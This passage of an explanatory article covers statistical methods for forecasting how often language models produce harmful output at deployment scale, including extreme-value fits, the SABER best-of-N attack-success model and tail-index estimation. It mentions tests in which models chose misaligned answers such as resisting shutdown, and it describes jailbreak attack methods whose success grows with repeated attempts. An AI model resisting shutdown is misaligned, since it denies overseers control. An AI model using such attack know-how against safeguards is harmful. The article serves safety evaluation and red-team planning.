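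Suppose the line gives a ψ of −1.5 at 100 queries and −1.0 at 1,000. Each tenfold increase then adds 0.5.

| Number of queries | Forecast ψ | Forecast p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.5 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | −1.0 | 0.066 |
| 10,000 | −0.5 | 0.19 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.37 |

Here a is −4.61 and b is −11.51. In one online version of the paper, b has the opposite sign, which would raise the forecast for 100,000 queries from 0.37 to 0.99. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the correct formula and test the method independently.

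Jones and colleagues justify the straight line by analogy with the training of language models, where the logarithm of prediction error falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the amount of training. Picking the best of n queries is also a kind of optimization, and −log p is the usual measure of prediction error. They offer this as intuition, not proof. A Gumbel limit doesn't guarantee a straight line either, because a normal distribution has the same limit but a curved tail. If ψ were normally distributed with the same values at 100 and 1,000 queries, the true p at 100,000 queries would be 0.28, not the 0.37 forecast from the straight line.

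The same line gives two other forecasts. One is the share of queries whose p exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example, about one query in 540,000 has a p above 0.5. The other is the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one failure when each of n queries gets one response:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The overall risk of a behaviour can be high across many queries even if no single query is likely to produce it. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the behaviour, about ten of the responses will show it.

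### How accurate were the forecasts?

For the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, all from 2024. In most tests, p was the probability that the target would produce one particular harmful sentence. The researchers could calculate this from the target's token probabilities without sampling responses, so these results contain no judge error. But p understates the risk, because the target could give the same information in other words.

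They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The mean error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50. For comparison, they also fitted a log-normal model, which treats all the ψ scores as normally distributed, and its mean error was 2.4, a factor of more than 200. The line's mean error fell from 2.0 with 100 evaluation queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the log-normal model's hardly changed.

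The line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Since the mean error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The line's forecast was too low, the dangerous direction for a developer, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal forecast.

Errors this large are partly a result of the scale. Changing ψ by 0.1 changes p by a factor of about ten when p is 1 in 10 billion, but only moves it to about 0.40 or 0.33 when p is 0.37. The probabilities of exact sentences were mostly tiny, so small errors in ψ became large errors in p.

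The method did much better in a test with larger probabilities. The researchers wrote 100,000 system prompts and measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions, such as resisting a shutdown. The method's mean logarithmic error was 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal model. The errors were 0.19 and 0.28, respectively, on the questions that need a forecast, where no evaluation prompt had raised p above 0.5. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's choices on short synthetic questions may be weak evidence of how it acts in a real task.

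A further test on Claude 3.5 Haiku used a more realistic measure of misuse: the share of 100 or 500 sampled responses to each query that contained a keyword from the harmful answer. The forecast's mean logarithmic error was 0.17, compared with 0.47 from simply using the highest p in the evaluation set. When p exceeded 0.5 for some query in the larger set but for none in the evaluation set, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

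This test has two weaknesses. It counts a refusal that mentions the keyword as a harmful answer, and its highest estimates are partly due to luck. If every query had a true p of 5%, the highest of 1,000 estimates from 100 responses each would typically be about 13%. Luck also inflates the highest estimates in the larger set, so comparing the forecast with them would not reveal the problem. More precise estimates would reduce this inflation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes using its estimates as inputs to the forecast, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* has already done so with estimates from importance sampling.

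A red team could also use the forecast to divide its budget. Jones and colleagues tested this on the choice between generating attack queries with Claude 3.5 Haiku and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet wrote better queries, but they assumed it cost 10 to 100 times as much. Choosing by the forecast gave the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecast gave the better one 79% of the time.

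The tests covered deployments at most about a thousand times larger than the evaluation, and the researchers drew both sets from the same distribution. They also assumed that adversaries don't adapt their queries to the target's responses. A developer can get closer to the deployment distribution by sampling from past use, but that sample won't include attacks invented later. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* mentions a deployment simulation from OpenAI that measures behaviour on realistic prompts but becomes imprecise for very rare events. The forecast also has no uncertainty interval. Jones and colleagues suggest adding one and warn that using only ten scores makes the result sensitive to the particular evaluation set.

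### Three sources of error

Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast's error into noise, curvature of the tail, and kinds of prompt that the evaluation set lacks.

The forecast is noisy even when the tail is perfectly straight. The slope is estimated from only the nine gaps between the ten highest scores, so its standard error is about a third of its value. In the worked example, a slope error of up to that size would put the forecast for 100,000 queries between about 0.25 and 0.49, even if the value at 1,000 were exactly right.

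The noise also tends to make forecasts too high. The method assumes that about 1 query in 1,000 exceeds the highest of 1,000 scores. But the line uses the logarithm of this share, and the average logarithm corresponds to about 1 in 1,800. For the tenth-highest score, the assumed share is off by only about 5%, so scores appear to rise faster with n than they do. This bias may help explain why the original forecasts were too low only 34% of the time.

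Curvature makes the forecast too high if the tail of ψ is lighter than exponential, as it is for normal scores, and too low if the tail is heavier.

The third source of error, and the most worrying for a red team, is a rare but unusually effective kind of attack that the small test misses. If one prompt in 300 belongs to such a kind, an evaluation with 44 prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment with 891 will probably contain at least one. Schwarzer and Niekum built a test like this, in which a small Qwen model had to keep a password secret. The forecast was usually too low because the common prompts carried little information about the rare ones, a problem that no method of fitting the line would fix.

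They found the same problem with real prompts. Using messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots, they measured the probability that a response began with an offensive word. For all eleven open models they tested, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast of the highest probability was too low and so understated the risk. In an example they picked to show a large error, the forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, although the larger set had only about eight times as many prompts as the evaluation set. The first word of a response is a narrow measure of harm, and all the prompts came from one collection.

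They fine-tune the target to make the forecast accurate. During training, they repeatedly split the prompts into a small and a large set and penalize errors in forecasting the large set's worst result from the small set. In the password test, this reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely. Without a safeguard, though, training can improve the forecast by making the target worse. In one such run, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

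### Forecasting success after many attempts

A second kind of forecast concerns repeated attempts at the same goals. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SABER, a method that uses a small number of attempts per goal to predict the attack success rate after many more.

SABER assumes that each goal has its own probability θ that a single attempt succeeds, and that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution. The density of θ is proportional to θ^(α−1)(1 − θ)^(β−1), where α and β are now the two parameters of the distribution. A goal remains unmet after N independent attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging over the distribution gives

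share of goals unmet = Γ(α + β)Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β)Γ(α + β + N)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N, this is close to

[Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

The most resistant goals produce the power law in N. After N attempts, the goals still unmet are mostly those with θ below about 1/N. Under a Beta distribution, the share of goals with θ below a small value x is proportional to x^α, so the unmet share falls as N^(−α). *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) had already derived this result for models that make repeated attempts at test problems.

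If the tester has measured the success rate after n attempts, the constant in front drops out:

unmet share after N = unmet share after n × (n/N)^α

For example, if attacks achieve 60% of goals within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the share of goals unachieved after 1,000 attempts is 0.4 × 10^(−0.4), or 16%, so the forecast success rate is 84%.

To estimate α, Feng and colleagues fit the Beta distribution to the number of successes on each harmful request, allowing for random variation in each count. They tested the method on 159 requests from HarmBench, using three attack methods, two targets (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges, for 12 combinations. In each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per request to find the true rates, then used 100 of those attempts per request to forecast the success rate after 1,000 attempts.

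The mean error over the 12 results was 1.66 percentage points, although the paper's introduction gives 1.25. A simpler method had a mean error of 12.04 points. It treats each request's observed success rate as the true probability, so it assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed.

SABER also explains how the ranking of attacks can change as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to letters and capitalization had a lower success rate on one attempt than a model trained to write adversarial text, but a higher one by 15 attempts. With one judge, the fitted α was 0.37 for the random changes and 0.16 for the trained model, and their success rates after 1,000 attempts were 93% and 75%.

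These results cover an easier problem than the one Jones and colleagues studied. The forecasts extend the number of attempts only tenfold, on the same requests. In half the combinations, the true success rate after 1,000 attempts was above 97%, which left little room for a forecast to be too high. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, by as much as six percentage points.

The Beta assumption passed a goodness-of-fit test in nine of the 12 combinations. The curve could still be wrong for the most resistant goals, because 100 attempts can hardly distinguish a θ of 1 in 10,000 from zero. This matters for longer forecasts because a Beta distribution implies that every goal eventually succeeds. In the example above, the forecast after 10,000 attempts is 94%, but if a quarter of the goals can never succeed, the true rate cannot exceed 75%. Feng and colleagues describe an extension with a separate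 share of unbreakable goals, and *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) replaces the single Beta distribution with a mixture of several.

SABER provides a confidence interval based on the uncertainty in α. If α were 0.4 with a standard error of 0.05, the 95% interval for the forecast of 84% would run from 80% to 87%. The interval is probably too narrow, because the formula treats the measured rate after n attempts as exact and does not allow for a wrong choice of curve.

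Judge errors can be larger than either. For the random text changes against Llama 3.1 8B, the actual success rate after 1,000 attempts was 98% according to one judge and 88% according to the other. SABER forecast each figure to within about one percentage point, so an accurate forecast of a judge's verdicts doesn't show how many of them are correct.

To estimate α, a tester should usually spread the available attempts over many goals. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts and an α of 0.4, the most precise estimate came from about ten attempts on each of 1,000 goals.

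### Estimating the tail index

Both forecasts fix a family of curves in advance. A tester who does not want to assume an exponential tail can instead estimate the tail's shape from the highest scores. The usual method is to choose a high threshold u and fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts y by which scores exceed it:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ is the tail index. A positive ξ means a heavy tail, zero means an exponential one, and a negative ξ means scores have an upper limit at u − σ/ξ. These cases correspond to the Fréchet, Gumbel and Weibull types.

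If a share s of scores exceed u, the score that one in n exceeds is

Q(n) = u + (σ/ξ) × [(ns)^ξ − 1]

As ξ approaches zero, this becomes u + σ log(ns), which increases linearly with log n. The line that Jones and colleagues fit is therefore the special case ξ = 0.

Small differences in ξ matter in a long forecast. Suppose the tail passes through the same two points as before, where ψ is −1.5 for 100 queries and −1.0 for 1,000.

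| Tail index of ψ | Forecast p at 100,000 queries | Forecast p at 10 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.93 |

In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) examined how easily estimates of the tail index ξ can mislead. Zhou tested whether ξ can distinguish language models that have the same average score and equally bad results in their worst tenth of responses. Four open models each completed up to 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and the classifier Detoxify gave each completion a probability of being toxic.

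Zhou fixed five checks before the full runs:

1. The two models' average scores must be practically equal.
2. Their averages over the worst tenth of responses must also be practically equal.
3. Each model must have enough scores above the threshold, with a minimum of 500.
4. A goodness-of-fit test must not reject the generalized Pareto curve.
5. The estimate of ξ must stay nearly the same when the threshold moves slightly.

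If a pair of models passes all five, the confidence intervals for ξ must not overlap, and the estimates must differ by more than 0.10.

A pilot study showed why the third check matters. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's input embeddings seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97, a difference of 0.28, and the fits passed the goodness-of-fit test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. Zhou presents the pilot result as one that a naive analyst could have published. However, the pilot had only 100 scores above the threshold for each condition, so the difference was only about one standard error from zero. The confidence intervals overlapped, and reporting them would have shown that the evidence for an effect was weak.

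The fourth check revealed a problem with Detoxify's scale, which runs from 0 to 1. A score with a ceiling cannot have a truly heavy tail, yet the four models appeared to have very heavy tails, with ξ between 0.9 and 1.2 for the top 5% of scores. For one model, the estimate changed from 1.21 to −1.01 when the threshold moved from the top 5% to the top 1%, where many scores crowd just below the ceiling. Zhou then applied the logit transform, log(s/(1 − s)), which removes the ceiling. After that, all four fits for the top 1% passed the goodness-of-fit test, and ξ lay between −0.18 and 0.

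The fifth check identified a chance result. At one of five thresholds, two models appeared to differ, with ξ values 0.139 apart and intervals that did not overlap. At the other four, no pair of models met the criteria. Searching several thresholds for the best result produces false findings in the same way as searching several prompts for the worst.

Zhou concludes that the tail index adds no useful information about these models, but there is little evidence for this. Only one pair of models was similar enough to compare, and its difference of 0.095 fell just short of the required 0.10. The final comparison also used only the top 1% of scores, about 300 per model, which is below the minimum in the third check. Zhou acknowledges that, on real data, the protocol has rejected doubtful findings but has not yet confirmed a genuine one.

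The sample-size calculation doesn't depend on these results. With k scores above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k. To detect a difference Δ between two models 80% of the time at the 5% level, each model needs at least

k = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + ξ)²/Δ²

For a Δ of 0.10 and a ξ near zero, this is about 1,570 scores above the threshold, or 31,400 prompts if 5% of scores exceed the threshold. Zhou's stricter criteria require more scores. In simulations with 1,500 scores above the threshold, those criteria detected a difference of 0.15 in 90% of cases.

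### What does this mean for the two forecasts?

The problem with bounded scores doesn't affect Jones and colleagues' method, because ψ has no ceiling. They also do not claim that two models have different tail indices, and they checked their forecasts against larger sets of queries. Zhou did not test their method.

The sample-size problem still affects the method, even though it assumes that ξ is zero instead of estimating it. The assumption avoids the noise of an estimate, but the evaluation cannot show whether it is right. By the same formula, detecting that a single tail has a ξ of 0.10 instead of zero takes about 780 scores above the threshold, and the method uses ten. A straight-looking plot of ten points is weak evidence, as was the goodness-of-fit test in Zhou's pilot.

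Using the ten highest scores is a choice of threshold, so the warning about thresholds also applies here. Schwarzer and Niekum used the top 50 of 250 scores for some of their WildChat tests because a line through fewer points was too noisy. A tester can repeat the forecast with the top 10, 20 and 50 scores. If the forecasts differ widely, none of them is very reliable, and reporting only the most reassuring one would be misleading.

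SABER doesn't fit a generalized Pareto curve, but its α describes the tail of very resistant goals in much the same way. Using all the goals to estimate α makes the estimate more precise, but it relies on the same Beta curve describing both ordinary and resistant goals. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) examines a related method that first sorts the observed success rates into bins, and shows a case where the Beta fit has problems even with simple simulated data.

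### Forecasts from clustered queries

Both forecasts assume that the queries or goals are independent, but those in the running example are not. Suppose the tester measures p for all 10,000 prompts and the ten highest scores come from one family of paraphrases, with ψ between −0.55 and −0.50. The line then rises by only 0.05 for each tenfold increase in queries, so it forecasts a ψ of −0.4, or a p of 0.22, for a million queries.

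Suppose the million queries come from 50,000 families instead of 500, and the highest score rises by 0.5 for each tenfold increase in the number of families. The highest ψ would then be about 0.5, so p would be 0.55. The forecast is too low because ten paraphrases of one request provide little information about how the model would respond to other requests.

A tester can avoid this by keeping only the highest score from each family and counting families instead of prompts. This leaves 500 scores, and the forecast applies to a number of new families with about 20 paraphrases each. To check the forecast, the tester has to keep all of a family's prompts in the same set, either the evaluation set or the larger one. Splitting prompts at random makes the forecast look better than it is because paraphrases of the same request end up in both sets, as probably happened in the earlier experiment with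 25 paraphrases per request.

SABER allows for one kind of clustering, since attempts at the same goal share its θ. It still assumes that, given θ, each attempt is an independent draw, which is false if an attacker learns from earlier attempts or a tester keeps reusing the same 20 wordings. Related goals can make the forecast's confidence interval much too narrow, though the forecast itself would not necessarily be wrong. If the tester counted the 10,000 prompts as separate goals and paraphrases of a request shared nearly the same θ, the standard error of α could be too small by a factor of up to about 4.5, the square root of 20.

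Clustering also raises the sample size needed to estimate a tail index. If all 20 paraphrases in a family always exceeded the threshold together, the 1,570 scores would have to come from 1,570 different families.

The judge scores in the running example cannot replace elicitation probabilities in any of these forecasts, because a trend in the worst score may reflect only the judge's errors. If all the responses are harmless and the judge's errors are independent, the typical worst score still rises from 3.72 for 10,000 prompts to 4.75 for a million.
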